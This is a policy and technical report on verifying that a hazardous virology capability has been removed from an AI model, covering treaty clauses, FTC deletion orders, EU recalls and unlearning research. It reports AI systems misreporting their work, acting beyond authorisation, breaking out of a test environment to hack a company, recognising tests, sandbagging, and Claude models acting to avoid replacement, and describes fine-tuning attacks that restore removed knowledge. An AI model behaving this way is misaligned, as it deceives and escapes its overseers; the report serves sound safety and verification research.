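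A model's test results can also change without any change to its weights. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test. A retained model that was legal might then become illegal through no fault of its owner. An agreement needs a rule for this case, or owners will have good reason to discourage research into better tests.

Tests are secondary in the MIRI draft. The technical body can evaluate models from declared training runs to decide whether the thresholds need to change, and it can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. That makes sense for a treaty about future systems. For a duty to remove a capability from an existing model, the definition should probably be based mainly on a test, with a list to identify the files and a compute budget to set how hard inspectors must try to restore the capability.

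Even a perfect measurement wouldn't determine what score to allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that confirming a score is below an agreed level doesn't show that the level addresses the real danger. For virology, someone would have to establish how a model's test answers relate to the practical help it could give in a laboratory, and states could easily disagree about this.

### Rules on training data

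An agreement could avoid some of these problems by regulating training data. Scher and Thiergart regard training without dangerous information as moderately easy to do but harder to verify. A developer can comply by filtering its dataset, but an inspector must establish that the developer trained on the dataset it presented and added nothing later.

Some of this looks feasible. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) outlines a protocol that could let a developer prove properties of a model's training data. The protocol works only for disclosed models, a limit the paper compares to New START inspections of known launchers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could attest whether a developer trained a model on particular types of data. The chips could also confirm that the size of a training run, or the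 model's test results, met requirements without revealing the exact figures.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is fairly optimistic about large-scale activity, meaning the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. It argues that states could eventually verify almost any rule that drafters can express as a measurable property of the models, data or code involved. Its examples include:

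- regular tests for dangerous capabilities
- a halt to developing or widely deploying a model while its security risks are unmanageable
- limits on military models, perhaps through restrictions on the use of weapons data

The technical methods still need substantial research, and none of the examples is a duty to destroy a model.

This optimism does not extend to small violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes in its scope a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering 100%, because a developer could break the latter with very little compute. The 90% figure is only an illustration. In the experiments by Roland and colleagues, the virology text amounted to about 0.25% of the general text, so the remaining 10% of the data would have room for it about 40 times over. A promise to leave out virology therefore has to hold for practically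 all the data, and inspectors are least able to confirm a rule that broad.

### Four views of what an agreement should do

Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance of general capability because they think it is the source of the danger. In their view, removing virology from a general model addresses one misuse but not the larger problem, which is that general systems could become able to automate AI research and eventually escape human control. They accept that their plan would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information. They also want the halt to come before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control the model's use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive measures.

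Others would remove narrow capabilities and keep developing the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports part of this case, finding that some types of training data, such as virology papers, contribute disproportionately to potentially dangerous capabilities, and that filtering is effective against some undesired capabilities. Anthropic and Roland and colleagues go further by building models with parts that an owner can remove. This approach preserves most of a model's value, but it works only if the dangerous capability can be separated from the knowledge around it.

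Joint custody would preserve the dangerous item but prevent any one party from using it alone. Scher and Thiergart describe methods that could do this, though they present them as ways to monitor a model's use. The weights could stay inside one closely guarded data centre, or owners could encrypt them so that only certain chips can read them. More speculatively, a monitored centre could run one layer of the model while other computers ran the rest, so that nobody could use the whole model without the centre. Scher and colleagues mention related options for hardware, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

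Custody would let vaccine researchers keep using the virology expert under supervision. It would also leave the hazardous capability intact, and a single insider could undo the arrangement by copying the weights. Like destruction, custody would fail if the owner had secretly copied the model before handing it over.

Opponents of AI arms control argue that a country would weaken itself by accepting limits that its rivals might evade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports similar reasoning in domestic politics, quoting an American legislator's fear of "ceding ground to China" through aggressive regulation and a Chinese view that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Scher and Thiergart concede that if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong security for model weights, it could regulate frontier AI through domestic law, at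 least for a while, and might not need an agreement.

That depends on a durable lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Domestic law also does nothing about a dangerous model that a rival already has.

These camps disagree partly about facts. If experiments showed that virology could be removed cleanly and stayed out, the case for narrow removal would be much stronger, although people who fear superintelligence would still want a limit on general models. Better ways of finding hidden copies would weaken the main objection to arms control. The choice between custody and destruction depends more on values, because it requires judging whether the legitimate uses of a virology expert are worth the risk of keeping one.

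Narrow removal seems the best aim for this hazard when the developer has filtered the training data or built a removable module. For a model trained in the ordinary way, keeping it in custody may be more honest than certifying a removal that a few minutes of fine-tuning could undo.

### How far diplomacy had gone

Governments were far from any of these arrangements in 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. The two countries had reached an understanding in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, and the MIRI draft sketches a hypothetical path that starts from it.

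The path starts with joint declarations, followed by annual confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems. These disclosures would exclude weights and algorithms. The two countries would also give notice of very large training runs, and would later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. No stage requires either country to destroy or withdraw a model. Negotiators would have to add such a duty separately, and states might find it harder to accept than a limit on future training because they would be giving up something they already use.

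### An illustrative clause for the virology model

The clause below is an example written for this report and does not come from any treaty or draft. It combines a list, a test and a compute budget. The numbers are placeholders for negotiators to debate.

1. **Declaration.** Within 30 days, the Party lists every copy of the original model and its derivatives, including checkpoints, backups and copies at contractors. It gives inspectors a commitment to each file and a list of the hazardous virology texts used in training.
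2. **Destruction.** The Party destroys every listed copy in front of inspectors, who first confirm that each file matches its commitment and is a working copy of the model. It does so when the retained model passes the test in paragraph 4, or after 180 days, whichever comes first. Until then, the Party may use the original only to prepare and check the retained model, and may not use it to write virology lessons.
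3. **Permitted reuse.** The Party keeps its chips, software and ordinary data. It may keep a retained model that it has made by excision, unlearning or retraining on filtered data. It may not train that model further on biology without the inspectors' approval.
4. **Test.** Inspectors put secret virology questions to the retained model and to an agreed reference model that never saw the hazardous texts. The retained model must score no higher. Inspectors then train both models on virology, using up to 10^22 FLOP for each. The retained model must need at least as much compute as the reference model to reach the forbidden score.
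5. **Later monitoring.** For ten years, inspectors may repeat the test at short notice on the model the Party actually runs, using any new method. If only a new method exposes the capability, the Party commits no violation provided it withdraws the model within seven days and repairs or destroys it.
6. **Dispute.** A Party that suspects an undeclared copy may demand an explanation within five days. It may then request an inspection of any site, which begins within 24 hours unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. The inspected Party has no vote.

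The relearning budget of 10^22 FLOP is roughly what 16 H100s could do in a week. The MIRI draft would let anyone own that many without monitoring, so the budget is a reasonable estimate of how much compute a party could use undetected. It is also very large for learning one subject, and both models might well reach the forbidden score long before using it up. The clause therefore compares the two models instead of requiring that the retained model never relearn.

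If an ordinary general model can learn dangerous virology in an hour, the clause allows the retained model to learn it just as quickly. A negotiator who regards general capability as the real danger would therefore reject the clause. Somebody also has to supply the reference model. Training one as capable as a frontier system would cost about as much as retraining the company's own model from scratch, so inspectors would probably have to use a smaller one and argue about how to scale the results.

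The 180-day deadline is also a compromise. The company will want to know that the retained model works before it deletes the original, but every extra week gives a thief or a dishonest employee more time to copy the original.

The voting rule in paragraph 6 follows the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than the MIRI draft, which requires consensus for a challenge inspection in a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council of 15 members and requires only a majority. That rule would be harder for one suspected country to obstruct, but probably also harder for the United States and China to accept.

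## What happened when companies were ordered to delete models or withdrew them

No company has yet had to satisfy a clause like that one. However, an American regulator has ordered several companies to delete trained models, and in 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cancelled a finished model while planning to reuse its core. These cases involved no treaty or foreign inspectors, but they show what companies give up in practice and how much evidence regulators ask for.

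### Models built from unlawfully collected data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, issued the deletion orders. In each of the three cases below, a company had built software with people's data that the FTC considered unlawfully collected. A company that deleted only the data would keep much of the benefit, so the FTC also ordered deletion of the models.

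Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users, and that it kept the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those files and the models it had developed from users' uploads. The order called these models "Affected Work Product", and its definition begins "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021).

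A year later, the FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-management app was open to children as young as eight. According to the Department of Justice, the companies paid $1.5 million in penalties. They had to destroy data collected without proper notice to parents and parental consent, unless the parents now agreed to let them keep it. They also had to destroy any models built with data from children.

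The third case concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops. Security Magazine reports that the 2023 order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Evidence it had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Files from closed accounts; models built from users' uploads | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement; compliance report after a year |
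| WW and Kurbo | Children's data held without parental consent; models built from children's data | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | Images of shoppers; algorithms built from them | 45 days for its own images; 60 days to identify recipients and tell them to delete | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

Unlike the draft AI agreements, these orders define a forbidden model by its origin. An AI agreement could use the same wording to require the destruction of every model developed in whole or in part from the hazardous virology texts. Inspectors would not need to measure a capability, and the company could not evade the requirement by renaming a file or changing a few weights, because the altered model would have the same origin.

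But a definition this broad leaves almost nothing to reuse. Under the FTC's wording, the virology company would have to delete the whole model even if virology text made up only a tiny share of the training data. The orders did not offer unlearning as an alternative, so the company would have to pay for pretraining again.

An origin rule also doesn't stop a developer from rebuilding the same capability with data from other sources. According to the law firm Weil, the final order let Everalbum keep developing face recognition as long as it obtained consent to use biometric information in this way. That makes sense in privacy law, because the offence was in how the company got the photos. But a dangerous virology model would be just as dangerous if it had learned the same material from lawfully obtained papers. Rite Aid's order came closer to what an arms agreement needs, because it banned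 the company from using facial recognition for five years, whatever data the system had learned from.

It is also unclear whether a deletion order covers successor models. Suppose a company uses the model it was ordered to delete to label a new set of photos, trains a new model on those labels, and then deletes the old one. A lawyer could argue that the new model was developed "in part" from the original data, but an inspector would find none of the forbidden photos in the new training set.

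### What counted as proof

WW and Kurbo had to swear to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that they had destroyed the affected models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), they also had to describe how they notified parents, give the number of accounts involved, and confirm that they had destroyed the data for which no parent had consented. An auditor could check those numbers against the companies' customer records. There was no comparable public register of the models, so the FTC had to rely on the companies to identify them.

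Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It also had to submit a compliance report to the FTC after a year. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for this report to be public, and MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC agreed. Outsiders can look for contradictions in a published report, although the company still writes it.

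Rite Aid's order did involve outside assessors, but according to the FTC their job was to assess the company's information security programme, which is different from searching for surviving copies of an algorithm. The chief executive had to certify every year that the company was following the order. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid also had to identify every third party that had received the images and instruct it to delete them. Such an instruction is useful, but Rite Aid had no obvious way to confirm that a recipient had obeyed it.

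No known public record shows that anyone inspected the companies' machines for leftover models in these three cases. However, FTC orders normally allow staff to demand documents, interviews and further sworn reports, so officials may have checked more than they disclosed.

Two of these companies had given reason for scepticism. The FTC had accused Everalbum of breaking a promise to delete users' photos, and then accepted its sworn statement that it had deleted its models. Rite Aid had been under an earlier FTC order since 2010, and the 2023 order (FTC (2023)) records the charge that it had violated the part requiring a security programme. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had assessed many of its suppliers' security orally and had no supporting documents. This doesn't show that either company lied about deletion, but the Rite Aid case suggests that a company can neglect an order that has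 been in force for years.

### Withdrawal under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act applies directly to general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has revealed. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

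The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Our virology company could then keep selling the general model after removing the hazardous capability, although the Act has no procedure for certifying such a removal.

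The Commission could examine the evidence more closely than the FTC did. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through the provider's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including source code. These powers are much closer to what an inspector would need to verify the third claim, that the retained model lacks the capability.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and there appears to be no public case of it using Article 93 to force a model off the market.

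Even a successful recall need not destroy the model. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Returning a dangerous model to its developer leaves the weights with the organisation that a disarmament agreement would be meant to take them from. The provider could still run the model internally or offer it in another country. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses a rival state would worry about most.

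Recalling a model is even less effective once its weights are public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, in a story Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help. But in internal tests it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head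 of safety systems, confirmed the decision in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to use the withdrawn product's base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the root cause of the problems, and apply reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour. The base model, the product's most expensive component, is roughly what pretraining produces, before later training shapes how the model acts.

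This is the closest commercial parallel to destroying a capability and reusing the rest, and it shows how strongly a developer prefers reuse to repeating pretraining. But OpenAI was trying to fix the model's behaviour and had no reason to remove its knowledge. A model normally acquires expert virology during pretraining, so in the virology example, keeping the base model as OpenAI did would also keep the hazard. OpenAI made the decision voluntarily, based on its own tests, and nobody required it to erase GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

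A model whose release is cancelled can still cause harm. Mint reports that many of the publicly known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that it never intended to release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed, unreleased model played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. A deactivated model's weights may still be on disk, so an inspector would need to know whether OpenAI deleted them or only stopped running the model.

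In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months. Most developers could not pretrain a frontier model from scratch in that time, so the new version may well share its base with the cancelled one, though Bloomberg's report does not establish whether it does.

The successor's test results were mixed. OpenAI's published safety report, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This seems similar to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, though it could have arisen separately. An owner who reuses a component may carry over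 a fault, and comparing the successor only with an older released model would not show whether it had improved on the cancelled one.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This matters for any agreement that relies on test scores, because a model could behave differently when it recognises an inspection. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, as its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. The cancellation delayed a product, but the company's dangerous capabilities kept growing.

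### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Some developers have reasons to keep models they no longer sell. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic's reasons included safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and the company hoped that a less final form of retirement would reduce the incentive to do so. It also noted that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. More speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, in which case deleting one could be an irreversible wrong.

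Anthropic made this promise about ordinary retirement, and a legal order would presumably override it, but preserving a model would still conflict with verifying its destruction. An inspector checking the second claim is trying to rule out any surviving copy, including one kept to protect the model's possible interests or to allow future research. Destruction also removes evidence, because if someone invents a better test in five years, inspectors can run it on the retained model but can no longer compare the results with the original.

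Joint custody would preserve the weights and satisfy most of Anthropic's reasons for keeping them, but it would leave the hazardous capability in existence. That risk seems too great for a model that could help kill a great many people, since the case for preservation rests on uncertain claims about model welfare and on research that other models could mostly support. The right choice is less obvious for a lesser hazard. Excision might be a compromise because most of the original model would remain, although it is unclear whether the model's interests, if it has any, would survive.

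### Why a rival state would want more than a certificate

A sworn statement is a reasonable tool for the FTC. The company is subject to the same legal system as the regulator, its executives can go to prison for perjury, and a disgruntled employee can report them. A face recognition system also earns money mainly when customers use it openly. A company that secretly kept a model it was ordered to delete would therefore take a serious legal risk for something it could hardly sell.

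A virology model is different because its owner could use it in secret, and a state might value a hidden copy more than any fine. If an American company certified to China that it had deleted such a model, China would depend on American prosecutors to punish a false certificate, and those prosecutors work for the government that might have asked the company to keep a copy. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese company's certificate.

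The person who signs may also be honest but mistaken. An executive can only certify the deletion of copies that the company knows about. A thief, a contractor who kept a backup, or an intelligence agency that secretly took the weights may still have others.

A certificate is still worth requiring because inspectors can test what it declares, for example by asking what happened to any checkpoint that appears in the training logs but not on the company's list.

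## Experiments on removing a capability from a finished model

To certify honestly that it has removed a capability, a company needs a way to remove it. Retraining on filtered data would require the virology company to pay for pretraining again, so researchers have looked for ways to change the finished weights instead.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning must produce a model statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the chosen data. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model close to that one in its weights or behaviour. Nearly all methods for large language models are approximate, and Bogen and colleagues point out that most only try to make unwanted output less likely.

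### How RMU works

One widely tested method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as training that pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping those on ordinary text close to their original values.

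Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. RMU's loss has one term for each aim:

> Loss = average over hazardous texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) denotes the activations at one chosen layer of the model being changed, on text x, and h₀(x) denotes those of the original model. The vector u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The number α balances the terms. Setting α too low damages the model's general abilities, and setting it too high leaves the virology capability in place.

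After this training, the later layers receive meaningless input whenever the text concerns dangerous viruses, so the model can do little better than guess.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It calculated its direction by comparing prompts about a novice and an expert. They found that adjusting three neighbouring layers was enough. This saves memory but leaves the weights in every other layer unchanged, including any information about viruses stored there.

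### What WMDP measures

The same paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Most unlearning experiments on hazardous knowledge now use it. On the small open model Zephyr-7B, the early method cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also badly damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology, the kind of benign knowledge the company would want to keep.

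Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge.

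The test still measures only knowledge. Li and colleagues expect a model with a low score to lack what an attacker needs, but they warn that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its facts into the steps of making a weapon. A model can also pick the right option through shortcuts in how the question is written. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) introduces two stricter versions of the biology test to reduce this problem, one of them in a fill-in-the-gap format. None of these versions measures whether a model could help someone troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure, which may matter more in practice than recalling a fact.

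### What a score near chance supports

Take a four-option test of 1,273 questions, roughly the size of WMDP's biology part. A model that guesses every answer should get 25% right, or about 318. Luck moves the result up or down, and the standard formula gives the 95% margin:

> 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

A pure guesser will therefore score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 19 times in 20.

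If the retained model scores 26%, the result is consistent with guessing and rules out the original model's level of performance on these questions in this format. It doesn't rule out a small remnant of knowledge. With the margin of error added, the model's true rate could be as high as 28.4%. A model could reach that rate by knowing 4.5% of the answers and guessing the rest, so the retained model might still know nearly 60 answers. If these all concerned one dangerous technique, the average wouldn't show how serious the remaining knowledge was. Inspectors should therefore look at each topic separately, although the margin grows as the number of questions shrinks and is 8.5 points for a topic with 100 questions.

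A score far below 25% needs an explanation too, because a model without the relevant knowledge should still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A developer may also train a model to do poorly on tests of an ability it still has.

The margin of error accounts only for chance. It doesn't show whether the questions were good, whether different wording would have drawn out more knowledge, or whether that knowledge is still in the weights.

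### Hidden facts and removed facts

Evidence from early 2024 gave some reason to think that unlearning had actually removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple detectors to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt to extract a hazardous answer succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

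A relearning test goes further by changing the weights. If unlearning merely blocked the model's access to its knowledge of virology, a little training should remove the block, and many facts should return together. If the facts are gone, the model has to learn each one again. But if an experimenter trains the model on the forgotten facts and then asks about those same facts, they can't tell whether the model remembered them or has just learned them.

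Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether facts remained in a model's weights after unlearning. They applied unlearning to a collection of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another. The year of one historical event, for example, doesn't reveal the year of another. Any improvement on the facts left out of retraining therefore had to come from information still in the weights.

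The researchers tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. For each set of facts, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157, then did the same with the original model for comparison. Most of the information learned in pretraining survived unlearning. On those facts, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or roughly 83% of the original's lead over chance.

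Two checks make the result more convincing. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them on some of those years. It scored at most 31.2% on the others, so the retraining leaked little information about them. They also prepared a model that scored only 35% but that they knew still contained the birthdays. Retraining raised its score to 83%.

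Recovering the facts shows that they were hidden, but failing to recover them doesn't prove that they are gone, because a method might hide each fact separately. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, and Deeb and Roger concede that it can't evaluate the removal of a skill such as coding. Much of what makes a virology expert dangerous is probably skill rather than knowledge of individual facts.

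### Undone in sixteen steps

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, producing 65 models of varying strength, and attacked each in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt or other input. The other six tampered with the weights or activations, and three of those were forms of fine-tuning.

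For some of the methods, the table gives the best model's biology score on WMDP and a rating of its general conversation from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
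| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Questions and clever prompts barely changed the score of representation rerouting, so an inspector who relied on them would have passed it. Fine-tuning, however, did raise scores, and it needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. So few examples could hardly have taught a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in it.

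TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up much better, but it left the model barely able to converse. A company could get the same result by damaging its model's general abilities.

Che and colleagues also found that relearning tests are useful for models whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best input attack. The same was true on 60 models for input attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Inspectors can therefore use a relearning test to get a cautious estimate of what unforeseen prompts might extract. However, all 65 models came from one small parent model, so the pattern may not hold for a frontier model.

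### What has changed since

These results describe the methods of 2024. Newer ones have made recovery slower, and researchers now understand better why the old ones failed.

In perhaps the most instructive experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. It still held most of what it needed for Korean, even though no test of outputs alone could have reliably told the two models apart.

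A blank network that copied the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. This suggested a remedy: unlearn first, then train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model, a process called distillation. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that starts from the unlearned model's own weights, partly overwritten with noise:

> starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

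In this formula, α controls how much of the old network is kept and β scales the noise. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves more of the network to repair. At its strongest setting, the method made relearning as difficult as perfect data filtering did, using 60–80% of the compute of retraining.

That saving is useful, but the experiment used models with about 100 million weights. For a frontier model like DeepSeek's V3, even 60% of the original compute is about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's cap on new training runs.

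Several methods that need less compute appeared in 2026. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeats Deeb and Roger's test on pairs of models with nearly equal scores after unlearning, and reports that its method leaves less to recover. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a technique to RMU that reduces recovery on a model with three billion weights and makes it easier to teach the model a new, harmless task. The second benefit matters for reuse because a defence that blocked all further learning would destroy much of a general model's value. The defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, described earlier, also slows recovery.

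These improvements are real against the attacks each paper tested, but none shows that a model could resist a state with a week of computing time.

Results on larger and newer models are also less reassuring. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a version of Qwen3.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Its biology score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, still well above chance. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, of the kind any developer might do to improve a product, the score rose to 78.3%. RMU was the best of the nine unlearning methods they compared. Researchers have responded partly by confining hazardous knowledge to parts of the model that an owner can cut out, as SGTM, GRAM and REX do.

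Jin and colleagues' result is a problem for an agreement because the virology company could pass its inspection, update its model in good faith, and find a month later that the model had regained much of its virology capability. A ban on further biology training might not prevent this, so inspectors would have to repeat the test after every substantial update.

### What the model can work out for itself

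Even perfect removal of the hazardous texts would not remove what a model can infer from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of school chemistry. A capable student can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from an ordinary curriculum, and a model might do the same. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove school chemistry too, which nobody wants.

They describe this as a problem of drawing boundaries. Removing only papers on weaponising viruses may take out too little, while removing all of virology would also lose the vaccine work. There is no natural line between the two, so the negotiators would have to decide where to draw it.

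A user can also supply the missing facts by pasting a hazardous paper into the prompt, which lets the model reason about material its weights don't contain. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology texts out of pretraining. The resulting models knew little of the hazardous material but could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

Bogen and colleagues are right that neither filtering nor unlearning can guarantee what a model will never produce, but removal can still be useful. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, scored much lower on hazardous biology, so they did not reconstruct all the missing knowledge from the remaining texts. A much larger frontier model would probably infer more. An agreement can reasonably promise that the retained model starts without specialized knowledge of virology, but not that a capable general model will never help a virologist.

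### Setting a relearning budget

A relearning budget is the amount of effort inspectors may put into bringing the capability back. It can serve as a pass mark, but negotiators need to decide what it should measure. Deeb and Roger's split test checks whether the facts are still in the weights, which helps assess the claim that the retained model lacks the capability. Training the model on all the hazardous texts and recording how quickly it improves helps assess whether anyone could regain the capability with little effort. A removal method might pass one test and fail the other, so inspectors should run both. Xue and colleagues warn that providers could present only the verification results that suit them, which is a good reason to name the tests in the agreement.

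Published experiments suggest how large the budget should be. Sixteen training steps would reveal the failure of most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on hazardous biology, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps at most. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, that much training takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could supply in around 13 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. The 10^22 FLOP in the illustrative treaty clause is about 800 times as much.

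Almost any capable model could learn the subject with that much compute, so the clause compares the retained model with a reference model. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows why this is necessary. Its unlearned models recovered less than a model retrained without the forgotten images on simple handwritten digits, but every one of them recovered more on photographs of faces. The models' behaviour immediately after unlearning did not predict which result would occur.

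The choice of training text also affects how much unlearned knowledge returns. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even harmless text restored some of it, and that text closer to the removed subject restored more. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology also brought back unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, but unrelated encyclopaedia text did not. Jin and colleagues used much more ordinary fine-tuning, and their results suggest that quantity can matter too. Inspectors should therefore try training the model on hazardous papers, permitted biology and a large sample of the company's usual training data.

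They also need to try a range of training settings, especially the learning rate, which determines how much the weights change at each step. A defence can look strong at one rate and fail at another. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* describes a sensible rule of stopping each attempt when the biology score passes 60% or when the model's uncertainty about text doubles, a sign that training is damaging the model.

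However, a wide search makes lucky results more likely. If inspectors make 20 independent attempts on a model that only guesses, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will score above 27.4%. They should use one set of questions to find the best attempt and a fresh set to score it.

Inspectors should also check that a model works before accepting low recovery as a pass. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave several unlearned versions of four models the same relearning budget. Some recovered almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so they had little to regain. Others had collapsed altogether, and further training partly repaired one of these. Without this check, a company could submit a broken model, pass the test, and repair the model afterwards.

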